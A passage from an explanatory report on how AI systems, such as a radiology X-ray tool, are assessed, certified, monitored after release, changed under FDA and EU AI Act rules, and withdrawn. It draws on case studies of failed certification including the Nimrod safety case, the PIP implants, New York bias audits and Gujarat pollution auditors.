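Neither the EU code nor the state laws lead to a certificate for a general-purpose model. Providers can use the code to show compliance, the Commission's evaluations can lead to penalties, and an Illinois audit produces a report, as would an AAL audit. Brundage and colleagues also envisage certifications at AAL-3 that weaken automatically when something important changes, but that level is still a plan.

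Narrower certificates are available. A developer can have its management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001, and a vendor can obtain an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent it selects. A notified body could certify the radiology assistant as a medical device if the evidence supported its intended purpose, because the maker can fix the model version, limit the tools and count the errors. None of these certificates would justify calling the underlying model safe in another company's product.

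## How assessors examine the evidence, and how certification fails

Even a certificate that names the right product, version and use can be worthless if the assessor examined the wrong evidence. Outsiders rarely see how assessors reach decisions, so most of what they know about bad assessments comes from official inquiries, court cases and a few researchers who repeated the assessors' work.

### An assessment from start to finish

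Suppose an independent body is assessing the X-ray tool. It first agrees the scope with the maker: one software release, fixed scanners, adult patients, and the claim that the software and the radiologist together miss fewer than 0.5% of collapsed lungs. The maker might ask to leave the radiologist's second look out of the scope because hospitals run it. The assessors would then have to drop the 0.5% claim, which depends on the radiologist, and certify only the software's own miss rate.

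Assessors next read the documents, mainly to find contradictions. If the risk file lists compressed images as a hazard but the test plan omits them, they can ask why. Notified bodies have started to use AI themselves, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*. An AI system could compare thousands of pages quickly, but a person still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

The assessors then sample records, and they should pick the sample themselves. Suppose they choose 30 at random from the hospital's several thousand records of second looks. If 5% of all the records show a late reading, they have a 79% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 26%. A random sample with no late readings is therefore weak evidence against a rare problem, so it helps to add records that look risky, such as those from night shifts.

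Interviews can reveal what the records don't. A night radiologist might explain that she saves the unflagged scans for the end of her shift, although the procedure requires her to read them within half an hour. She is more likely to admit this if her manager isn't in the room.

The best evidence about performance is a test the assessors run themselves. If they can't, they can watch the maker's staff run it, preferably on scans the assessors brought. If the maker supplies the scans, an observer can confirm the score but can't tell whether the scans were typical.

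Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, assessors grade a shortfall as major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor otherwise. One unsigned training record would be minor, while not measuring what the second look catches would be major. Several minor shortfalls can also count as a major one if they point to the same underlying failure.

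The certifier has to verify that a major shortfall has been corrected before it grants the certificate, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. A correction also has to address the cause. If 12 unflagged scans never reached a radiologist, sending them now helps those 12 patients, but the assessors also need evidence that the maker has fixed whatever stopped the scans from getting through.

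Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision on certification. Auditors who have spent a week with a client's staff may find it hard to refuse a certificate. An outsider also has to rely on what the team wrote down, so gaps in the team's reasoning are easier to see.

### Questions that expose a weak file

Assessors can check whether the maker tested the version it sells by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and sold files, but they have to compare the settings too. A maker could test its software at a sensitive setting that misses 6% of collapsed lungs, then ship identical files at a setting that raises fewer false alarms but misses 9%.

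Assessors also need to know whether a system's safeguards were on during testing. The note-taking tool TORTUS exceeded its intended purpose about twice as often with its safeguards off as with them on, so assessors can't interpret a test result if the report omits this setting.

If the developers had access to the test data, the score may overstate the system's performance. Access logs are better evidence than a signed statement, because developers can see test scans by accident, for instance when two teams share a storage folder.

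Assessors should also check which failures the maker left out. Suppose the maker reports 60 misses among 1,000 collapsed lungs, but the hospital's records show that it supplied 1,050. The maker excluded 50 scans for poor image quality, and the software would have missed 20 of them. Including those scans gives 80 misses in 1,050, or 7.6%. That is still under the 8% limit in the safety case, but the sample is too small to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 8%. Excluding poor images may be fair if the software rejects such scans in use. If it doesn't, the hospital should expect a miss rate of about 7.6%.

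The table lists common ways in which certification fails, with signs that a reader of the file could notice.

| What goes wrong | Sign | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor examines the wrong object | The evidence comes from procedures, or from data that the product didn't generate | French breast implants, hiring software in New York |
| The scope is too narrow | The client decided what to include and gave no reasons | Hiring software in New York |
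| The assessor checks paperwork without testing | The report cites documents and contains no measurements by the assessor | French breast implants |
| The authors choose evidence that confirms the claim | The file contains no failed tests, or leaves serious hazards unresolved | A British military aircraft |
| The assessor depends on the client's fees | The price is below the cost of the work, and results cluster just inside the limit | Factories in Gujarat, India |
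| The assessor lacks competence or access | A second reviewer finds many more problems in the same file | Hiring software in New York |

### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, which held the design information, had written the aircraft's safety case with a team at the defence ministry, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

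Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Instead, according to passages of the review reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a "tick-box" exercise.

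A long record is some evidence of safety, but less than the team assumed. By the calculation used earlier for road miles, 300,000 flying hours without a fire would show with 95% confidence only that fires happen less than once per 100,000 hours. The record is also weaker evidence if the aircraft has since aged or been modified.

The authors did gather evidence. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that Haddon-Cave called their work "archaeological" because they dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe and did not look for ways in which it wasn't. This approach can produce a file of accurate documents that still misses the main danger. In a later speech, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave described the result as a large amount of paper declaring that the aircraft was safe when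 it "manifestly was not".

The Review found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in the hazard log "open" and 30% "unclassified" when it finished its part of the work. It also criticised the ministry and QinetiQ for not asking intelligent questions. An adviser who asked how many hazards were still open would have had good reason to withhold support.

The maker of the X-ray tool could make the same mistake by treating years of use without complaints as proof of safety. A hospital that misses a collapsed lung may never connect the patient's decline with the software, and so never complain. The assessors would learn more by asking what the maker did to look for missed cases.

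### What the auditors of PIP did not open

In 2010, French authorities discovered that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's quality system for European certification. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the company eight times, always by appointment, and never examined the business records or had the implants inspected.

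By the time the patients sued, PIP was insolvent. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had had her implants removed, claimed damages from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

In February 2017 the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law then in force to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, but had to act once there was evidence that a device might not comply. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the court saw protecting patients as the purpose of a notified body's role, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from one. Courts in Germany and France have since reached different conclusions.

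The rule about evidence was weak because the manufacturer controlled most of the evidence. A discrepancy in the invoices would oblige an auditor to examine them, but she wouldn't find it unless she had already done so. The fault therefore lay partly in the law, which let a body certify PIP's quality system without testing its products.

The EU has since tightened its law. Its 2017 medical device regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, during which the notified body tests a sample of devices or checks a sample from the production process. The proposed reform of device law would largely abolish these audits, according to the TÜV-Verband's July 2026 statement *Medizinprodukte*. The TÜV bodies earn money from audits, but the PIP case is a good reason to keep them.

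An equivalent check for software would be cheap. An assessor could obtain the X-ray software from a hospital that already uses it, without telling the maker, and run it on scans the maker has never seen. This would catch a maker that submitted one version for assessment and sold another.

### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on hiring software to have it independently audited every year for racial and gender bias and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.9. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still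 comply.

Few employers published audit reports at first. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found reports from 18. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a company that gives the software's score more weight than any other factor, but not one that gives the score slightly less weight than another factor. Outsiders can't check how much weight a company gives the score.

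Employers also have a reason to stay silent. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year. Published figures could help rejected applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

The audits that did appear were often poor evidence. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of them, published in 44 reports by November 2024. In some, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores don't systematically favour any group, so the software will tend to look fair even if it is badly biased. Such audits were unusual, since only 16% of the reports used invented or other "test" data. But the law also lets auditors pool real data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that included none of its own applicants.

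Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose another 50 people in the example above had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected every one, it would have selected 45 of 150 women, and their ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.9. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this worst case is unlikely. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but they published their data and code so that others can check the result.

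Most employers lease hiring software from a vendor, and Wright and colleagues note that usually neither the employer nor its auditor can examine the vendor's system or training data. An auditor may be able to calculate that a ratio is low but not find out why.

The city agency that enforces the law did little to check the auditors' work. It reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

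The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and its commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). More staff could improve the reviews of published audits, but employers will still decide whether the law applies to them unless the city changes its rules.

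### Changing who pays the auditor

In each of these cases, the client chose and paid the outside assessor or adviser. Evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have had to hire environmental auditors since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things together:

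- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. Repeat measurements showed that 29% of audit readings were falsely reported as within the limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. In the experiment, auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit.

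Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The new rules cut the average gap between the auditors' readings and the engineers' by nearly 70%. Many audit firms worked in both groups of factories at the same time and reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement was not just a result of better firms joining the scheme.

Honest audits also led the factories to reduce their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. But the audits didn't bring most offenders into compliance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

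Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced most of them as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

### How far this carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is much the same. A medical device maker in the EU chooses and pays its notified body, and an employer in New York chooses and pays its bias auditor. The back-checks would also transfer well to products with a measurable error rate. Suppose an assessor reported that X-ray software missed 4% of collapsed lungs when it really missed 8%. A second tester with 200 hidden scans of collapsed lungs would find about 16 misses instead of the expected 8, and would usually notice the difference. But 200 cases are too few to distinguish a joint miss rate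 of 0.3% from one of 0.6%, because the tester would expect about one miss or none at either rate.

Paying auditors for accuracy is harder when they are making judgements. Two competent assessors can disagree about whether a safety case answers an objection, and no instrument can show who is right. A bonus for agreeing with a second assessor would reward auditors for guessing that assessor's opinion. Regulators could still have a second team review a random sample of cases, as the Comptroller's staff did for the New York audits, and investigate large differences without tying pay to them.

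Random assignment of auditors works only if clients can't avoid it. A company that wants a voluntary certificate can switch to a certifier that lets it choose its auditor, so random assignment suits compulsory assessments better. Random assignment also requires enough qualified assessors. For the most capable general-purpose models, where an audit can take months and needs access to company secrets, a regulator might have only two or three firms to draw from. Central payment would still help, because the auditors' income would no longer depend on pleasing the developer.

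Gujarat's regulator could also shut a factory or cut off its electricity. Making reports about AI systems more honest will probably have less effect if nobody can impose penalties based on them.

### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance identifies a shortage of skilled people, and problems with the quality of assurance, access to information and the speed at which AI changes. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a law firm's summary, says it is unclear what standards assurance should meet and that UKAS, the national accreditation body, had not accredited existing AI assurance certifications. Assessors need to know about machine learning, law, ethics, data governance and technical standards, and few people know all of these subjects.

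These problems could limit the market's growth, although forecasts of that growth are a poor guide. The market was worth about £1 billion in 2024. An earlier UK government study estimated that it could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035, while DSIT, the ministry behind the roadmap, puts the figure at £18.8 billion if barriers to adopting AI are removed.

The ministry considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering the professionals who do the work, certifying the assurance process, and accrediting the firms. It chose to start with the professionals. Wiggin (2025), another law firm, quotes its reason for not yet doing the other two, which is that the market is too young for "generalisable requirements" for every assurance firm. This makes sense, because testing an X-ray tool has little in common with searching a chatbot for dangerous capabilities. Trained assessors can also adapt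 as methods improve, while a standard written too early could lock in weak methods.

In its roadmap, Keir Starmer's government promised a consortium to develop the profession, a framework of skills and a fund for new assurance methods. *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*, from BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, supports having the consortium write a professional code and recommend routes to registration and certification. UKAS has since taken one concrete step by accrediting BSI to certify AI management systems, but this doesn't create a qualification for the people who test AI products. Starmer's government left office in 2026, so the rest of the plan depends on its successor.

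Gujarat's factory audits give reason to doubt that a profession of AI assessors will be enough by itself. Audit teams there already needed degrees in subjects such as environmental engineering and chemistry, and the regulator recertified them every two years. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors still reported false readings under this system, and many of the same firms became more accurate when someone other than the factory chose the auditor, paid the fee and checked the results. A register of AI assessors would help buyers avoid incompetent ones, but the UK would also need to change how assessors get their work and who checks it.

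## Keeping a certificate valid: monitoring, changes and withdrawal

Even an honest, thorough assessment can be out of date within a year. Suppose a certifier approves the X-ray tool in January. By December the hospital has bought a new scanner, its radiologists have come to expect the software to be right, and a night post in radiology is vacant. The certificate hasn't expired, but much of the evidence behind it is about conditions that have since changed.

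### How an approval goes out of date

A new version of the model is the most obvious change, but a system's hardware, surroundings and use can also change while its software stays the same. *AssuranceOps*, an article by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, gives the example of a camera system that detects obstacles for an autonomous ship. Fog can set in, the camera can wear, and the ship can enter a port full of objects that were not in the model's training data. The crew can also start relying on the system in ways that nobody planned for.

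*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends watching for two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs stop resembling the training data, which can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, if doctors decided that very small collapses no longer needed urgent attention, a flag on one would become a false alarm.

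An assurance case makes such changes easier to notice because it lists the assumptions behind its claims. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026), a paper on automated vehicles, describes a recommendation to attach "safety performance indicators" to the claims in a safety case, so that measurements show whether the assumptions still hold. Somebody also has to decide in advance which result is unacceptable, who must respond and what they will do. For the X-ray tool, the list might look like this:

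| Assumption | Measurement | Limit | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses no more than it did in tests | Collapsed lungs that radiologists find on unflagged scans | 14 in three months | Clinical safety officer | Review the cases with the maker |
| Radiologists catch most of what the software misses | Archived scans of software misses, slipped into the reading list | 7 of 60 overlooked in three months | Head of radiology | Add another reader and look for the cause |
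| The second look is prompt | Time from scan to second look | More than 5% take over 30 minutes in any week | Duty manager | Call in a radiologist or stop using the tool |
| Scans are uncompressed and come from approved scanners | Information in the image file | Any exception | Hospital IT | Send the scan straight to a radiologist |
| The software and its settings are the ones assessed | Digital fingerprint and settings file | Any difference | Maker | Restore the assessed version |

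The owner needs the authority to carry out the action. If the duty manager can't call in a radiologist at 3 a.m. or switch off the tool, second looks will continue to be late.

### What a year of counting can detect

The most direct measurement is the number of patients whom both the software and the radiologist miss. At 50 collapsed lungs a month, the hospital sees 600 a year. With a joint miss rate of 0.3%, it should expect 1.8 missed patients a year, but the number will vary by chance. If misses are independent, the chance of exactly k in a year is approximately:

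mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

Here m is the expected number. Suppose the hospital sounds an alarm at five misses in a year:

| True joint miss rate | Expected misses a year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.8 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 3.0 | 18% |
| 0.6% | 3.6 | 29% |
| 1.2% | 7.2 | 84% |

The alarm rarely sounds without cause and usually detects a fourfold rise in the miss rate, but it would probably not detect a rate just above the 0.5% ceiling. An alarm set at three misses would be more sensitive, but it would sound in 27% of years even at the acceptable rate of 0.3%.

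Counting misses is also slow. At a rate of 1.2%, the fifth miss takes more than eight months on average, and by then five patients have gone undiagnosed. The hospital can only count the misses it hears about. If it learns of half of them, perhaps because the other patients go elsewhere for treatment, the chance of catching a rise to 1.2% falls from 84% to 29%.

The maker could combine the results of ten such hospitals and collect 600 cases in about five weeks. But if one hospital had a miss rate of 1.2% and the other nine had 0.3%, the combined rate would be 0.39%, well below the ceiling. The maker therefore also has to check each hospital separately.

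Vehicle regulators distinguish lagging indicators, which record outcomes such as crashes, from leading indicators, which record warning signs such as near misses, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For the hospital, a near miss is a collapsed lung that the software misses but the radiologist finds. If the software misses 6% of collapsed lungs and the radiologist misses 5% of those, the hospital should see about 8.6 near misses in three months. If the software's miss rate doubled to 12%, the hospital would see about 17. An alarm set at 14 near misses would go off falsely in about 5% of quarters and detect the doubling 81% of the time. The same doubling would raise the share of collapsed lungs that both miss to only 0.6%, which the yearly alarm would detect 29% of the time.

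But this indicator is misleading if the radiologist gets worse. If she began to overlook 20% of the software's misses, she would find about seven in three months instead of 8.6, and the software would seem to have improved. So the hospital also slips archived scans into her list to test her. If she normally overlooks 5% of them, she has a 3% chance of overlooking seven or more out of 60, but the chance rises to 97% if she begins to overlook 20%. Knowing that some scans are tests may keep her alert, which is good for patients, but the hospital then can't stop the tests without weakening its safety case.

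The hospital can also watch the share of scans that the software flags, but a steady share is weak evidence that the miss rate hasn't risen. The software flags about 350 of the hospital's 2,500 scans a month, most of them wrongly. If its miss rate quadrupled from 6% to 24%, it would flag only about nine fewer scans a month, which is well within normal variation.

### Four ways of overseeing a system in use

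Certifiers and regulators mostly learn about problems from the companies they oversee, but they require different information:

| Oversight | Routine check | Deadline for incident reports | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Surveillance audits at about 12 and 24 months, then full reassessment | Set by the certifier's contract | Certifier |
| EU AI Act | The provider's own monitoring plan | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
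| EU rules for driverless vehicles | Yearly report | Immediately for serious collisions, one month for some other problems | Approval and market surveillance authorities, and the Commission |
| EU medical device law | Periodic safety report from makers of all but the lowest-risk devices | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat | National device authority |
| US medical device law | FDA inspections | Usually 30 days for makers and 10 working days for hospitals | FDA, and the maker for hospital reports |

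Surveillance audits of a management system check whether the company has corrected earlier shortfalls, but like the first audit they rely on samples, so they are a poor way to find out that one product has got worse. If the auditors pick four of the maker's 20 products at random each time, there is a 64% chance that they won't open the X-ray tool's file in either surveillance audit. A maker that updates its tool every two months would release 12 versions in those two years.

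The AI Act relies on the provider to monitor each high-risk system. *Article 72* requires a monitoring plan as part of the technical file. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that the system still meets the requirements and, where relevant, must consider how it interacts with other AI systems. The duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data from police forces that use the system, although mistakes in police use can be especially serious. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan, only three months before the requirements for stand-alone systems apply. A manufacturer that already has a monitoring plan under product law can add the AI Act's elements to it.

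Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadlines in the table. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries. If the X-ray tool missed a collapsed lung and the patient died, the maker would report the death under device law.

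Driverless vehicles have the most specific rules. The EU's 2022 regulation (on EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to report a collision without delay if the automated system was driving and someone needs medical care, an airbag inflates or the damage exceeds a threshold. They have a month to report other problems that need a remedy, such as driving outside the operational domain or failing to reach a safe stop. Once a year, they must also show that the vehicle's performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. The yearly figures are rates per hour or kilometre, so a vehicle doesn't appear more dangerous just because it is driven more.

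The new UN instruments require similar monitoring. Sidley explain that, under the draft GTR, manufacturers must investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, then use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2025 paper on the UN approach, adds that monitoring should give early warning when a vehicle stops behaving like the one that passed the assessment. However, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational", because periodic inspections were not designed for software that changes between visits. The EU-funded CERTAIN project is developing a monitoring system to fill this gap.

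Medical device law depends more on individual reports. In the US, a hospital must report deaths linked to a device to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. The maker must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. This works for a device that breaks, but a missed collapsed lung may not count as a malfunction, because the maker has stated that the software misses 6% of them. If the rate rose to 12%, each miss would still look normal on its own. EU law partly deals with this by requiring makers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious in themselves. A rise in near misses could qualify, but the maker would know about it only if hospitals sent their figures.

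Aviation has less guidance on monitoring machine learning in service. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes this guidance as vague or dependent on what developers and operators decide. It proposes a framework that includes drift detection and oversight of retraining, but the framework is conceptual.

### Which changes reopen the assessment

Regulators sort changes into those the maker can make after checking them itself, those an assessor has approved in advance, and those that need a new assessment. They do this because reassessing a system after every small change, such as a corrected spelling mistake, would waste the assessor's time and discourage the maker from fixing things. Letting the maker decide freely which changes need reassessment would make the first assessment almost meaningless.

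In the US, the maker of a cleared device first considers whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. If so, the maker normally needs a new clearance. If not, it records its reasons and makes the change. Correcting a label on the screen would usually not need a new clearance, but extending the X-ray tool to children normally would.

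Even minor changes need checking, because software parts interact. For example, a new image viewer could weaken the second look if it displayed small collapses less clearly. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes an impact assessment and an update to the safety case in its process for managing changes after release.

### Approving a retrained model in advance

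The FDA's predetermined change control plan has three parts, the first of which describes the planned changes. For example, the maker of the X-ray tool could state that it will retrain its model twice a year on new adult scans from approved scanners, without changing the intended use. A promise to "improve the model using new data" would be too vague for a reviewer to judge.

The second part, the protocol, covers how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The maker could require each version to miss at most 8% of collapsed lungs on every approved scanner and wrongly flag at most 15% of other scans. It would test each version on hidden scans and keep the old version ready in case the new one failed in use.

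The limits should be fixed. If the protocol only required each version's miss rate to be no more than half a percentage point above the previous version's, eight updates could raise it from 6% to 10%.

The third part is the impact assessment, where the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. For the X-ray tool, the most important risk, which is easy to overlook, is that better software could lead the software and radiologist together to miss more cases. Suppose retraining reduces the software's miss rate from 6% to 4.5%, but the cases it still misses are harder, so the radiologist overlooks 13% of them instead of 5%. The joint miss rate then rises from 0.3% to almost 0.6%, and only a new reading trial would reveal the increase.

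If the FDA authorises the plan and a new version passes every test, the maker can release it without another submission. If the version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. Under US law, another company that uses the tool as its predicate has to compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, not with a later one released under the plan.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

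The AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduce with its amendments, treats a change after release as a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements (Article 3(23)). A change to the intended purpose can also count. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even if it stays with the same user.

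If the maker of the X-ray tool described the retraining every six months and the performance limits in its first assessment, a new version within those limits shouldn't count as a substantial modification. If it hadn't planned the retraining, it would have to check whether the new version still met the requirements for accuracy, data and human oversight. Adding children's scans would change the intended purpose and reopen the assessment. The maker would also have to follow medical device law, which may require the notified body to approve changes to the device.

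It is still unclear which changes count as substantial modifications for models like this one. Article 43(4) expressly exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn in use. The X-ray model stops learning before release and changes only when the maker retrains it, so the maker has to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition of substantial modification. Planned retraining should probably be exempt too, since retraining under the maker's control is easier to check than learning in use. The Commission plans to write guidelines on substantial modification, according to a Commission document on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments.

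The AI Act and the FDA differ more in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a change control plan before the maker can use it, and a notified body would see the planned changes to the X-ray tool. But the provider of hiring software assesses its own system, so it can decide which future changes won't need a new assessment. It could describe its planned changes so broadly that almost nothing would require one, and nobody outside the company would have to review the changes before they took effect.

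Users can also trigger a new assessment. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, warns that organisations that modify a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. If the hospital lowered the software's sensitivity to reduce false alarms, and the maker hadn't allowed for that setting, the hospital could become responsible for the assessment.

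### Assurance cases that change with the system

A company that updates its model every week can't rewrite a long safety case by hand each time. Many machine-learning teams already automate training, testing, release and monitoring, a practice called MLOps. DNV proposes connecting the assurance case to this process, an approach it calls AssuranceOps. An event such as a new model, a fault or an unexpected measurement prompts the team to find the claims it affects, decide which evidence is still valid and collect what is missing.

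If the hospital changed its night rota, the team would review the evidence about the second look but could keep the software's test results. DNV expect that limiting the work to the affected parts will avoid expensive recertification. This is reasonable for a change of rota or scanner, but the team would still have to repeat all the tests of the model after retraining it. DNV describe how the approach should work but don't report a trial. They also sell assurance, so independent evidence would be useful.

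Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* gives a more detailed design, the Composable Assurance Framework. Its basic unit is a small digital record that links a claim to a particular file, such as a model or dataset. The record lists the property, the measure, the result and the test conditions, with a description for human readers. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the file, so the software can detect whether someone has replaced the file since the test.

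Rules then determine how the records combine. One updates a claim when a component changes, another combines claims about several components, and a third makes one claim depend on others. For example, a model's test score might count only if its training finished properly. When a file changes, the software rechecks the claims that depend on it and blocks the release if any of them breaks a limit.

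Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The first 8,000 documents have an accuracy score of 95%, and the team adds 2,000 with a score of 80%. The software calculates a weighted average of 92% and attaches it to the combined collection. This average is correct for the collection as a whole, but users may not consult all the documents equally. If half of their questions concerned the new documents, the average accuracy of the material they used would be 87.5%.

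After release, the chatbot's factual error rate rises from 2% to 5% in a sample of 1,000 answers. This exceeds the 3% limit, so the software alerts the engineers. It also restores the previous version because the rate is above 4%. Zhao suggests that the errors increased because users had started asking about subjects that the documents didn't cover well. In that case, automatically restoring the previous version might not reduce the errors.

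The limits also need to allow for how often the team tests. With a true error rate of 2%, about one sample in 50 would show 3% or more by chance. A team that tested a fresh sample every week would get roughly one false alarm a year, which is tolerable. If it tested every hour, it would get several a week.

Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept. The example and prototype show that software can keep records, combine them by fixed rules and block a release that breaks a limit. They don't show that the combined results predict safety in use, or that the method works for a hospital or vehicle fleet. Zhao argues from an analysis of the computing steps that the checks should take seconds even in large projects. This excludes the time needed to produce the evidence, and a reading trial with ten radiologists would still take weeks.

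### Whether automated evidence replaces judgement

Automating a check can make the judgements behind it harder to see. In Zhao's example, somebody chose the 3% limit, decided what counted as a factual error, and relied on another program to detect such errors. Once these choices are built into software, a green light on a dashboard can look like an objective finding. If the limit were wrong, the software would still use it to approve every release.

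Zhao proposes requiring a signed statement from an expert where numbers aren't enough, such as in an ethical review. The software would refuse to release the system without the signature. The chatbot demonstration did not include this extension. The requirement would help if the experts had time to do the work, but a reviewer who had to sign 50 statements a week might start to trust the software the way radiologists trust an AI result.

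Software should be able to stop a release on its own, for instance if the file's fingerprint doesn't match that of the tested model. A named person should approve any release where the change affects an argument and not just a number. For the X-ray tool, software can count how many archived scans the radiologist overlooks, but a person still has to decide whether those scans resemble the ones that the new version misses.

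### Who can stop a system

"Withdrawal" can refer to a certificate or to an AI system. When a certifier withdraws a certificate, it revokes its statement that the holder meets the requirements. Under the AI Act, withdrawing a system means preventing copies in the supply chain from reaching buyers. A recall goes further and requires the provider to get installed copies back, take them out of service or disable them.

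| Who acts | What they can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own use of the tool | Use in other hospitals |
| Maker | Sales and, through a recall, use | Use of copies it can't reach |
| Certifier of the management system | The maker's right to claim certification | Sales and use of the product |
| Notified body | The certificate the maker needs for EU sales | Use of installed copies |
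| National authority | Sales and use in its country | Use elsewhere |

A management-system certifier can suspend a certificate if the holder seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit. Suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the holder still hasn't fixed the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers. These actions change the status or scope of the certificate but don't themselves remove a dangerous product from use in a hospital.

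Under the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. An authority that finds a breach can order the same measures and set a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the provider doesn't act, the authority can ban or restrict the system. In the US, manufacturers start most medical device recalls, but the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

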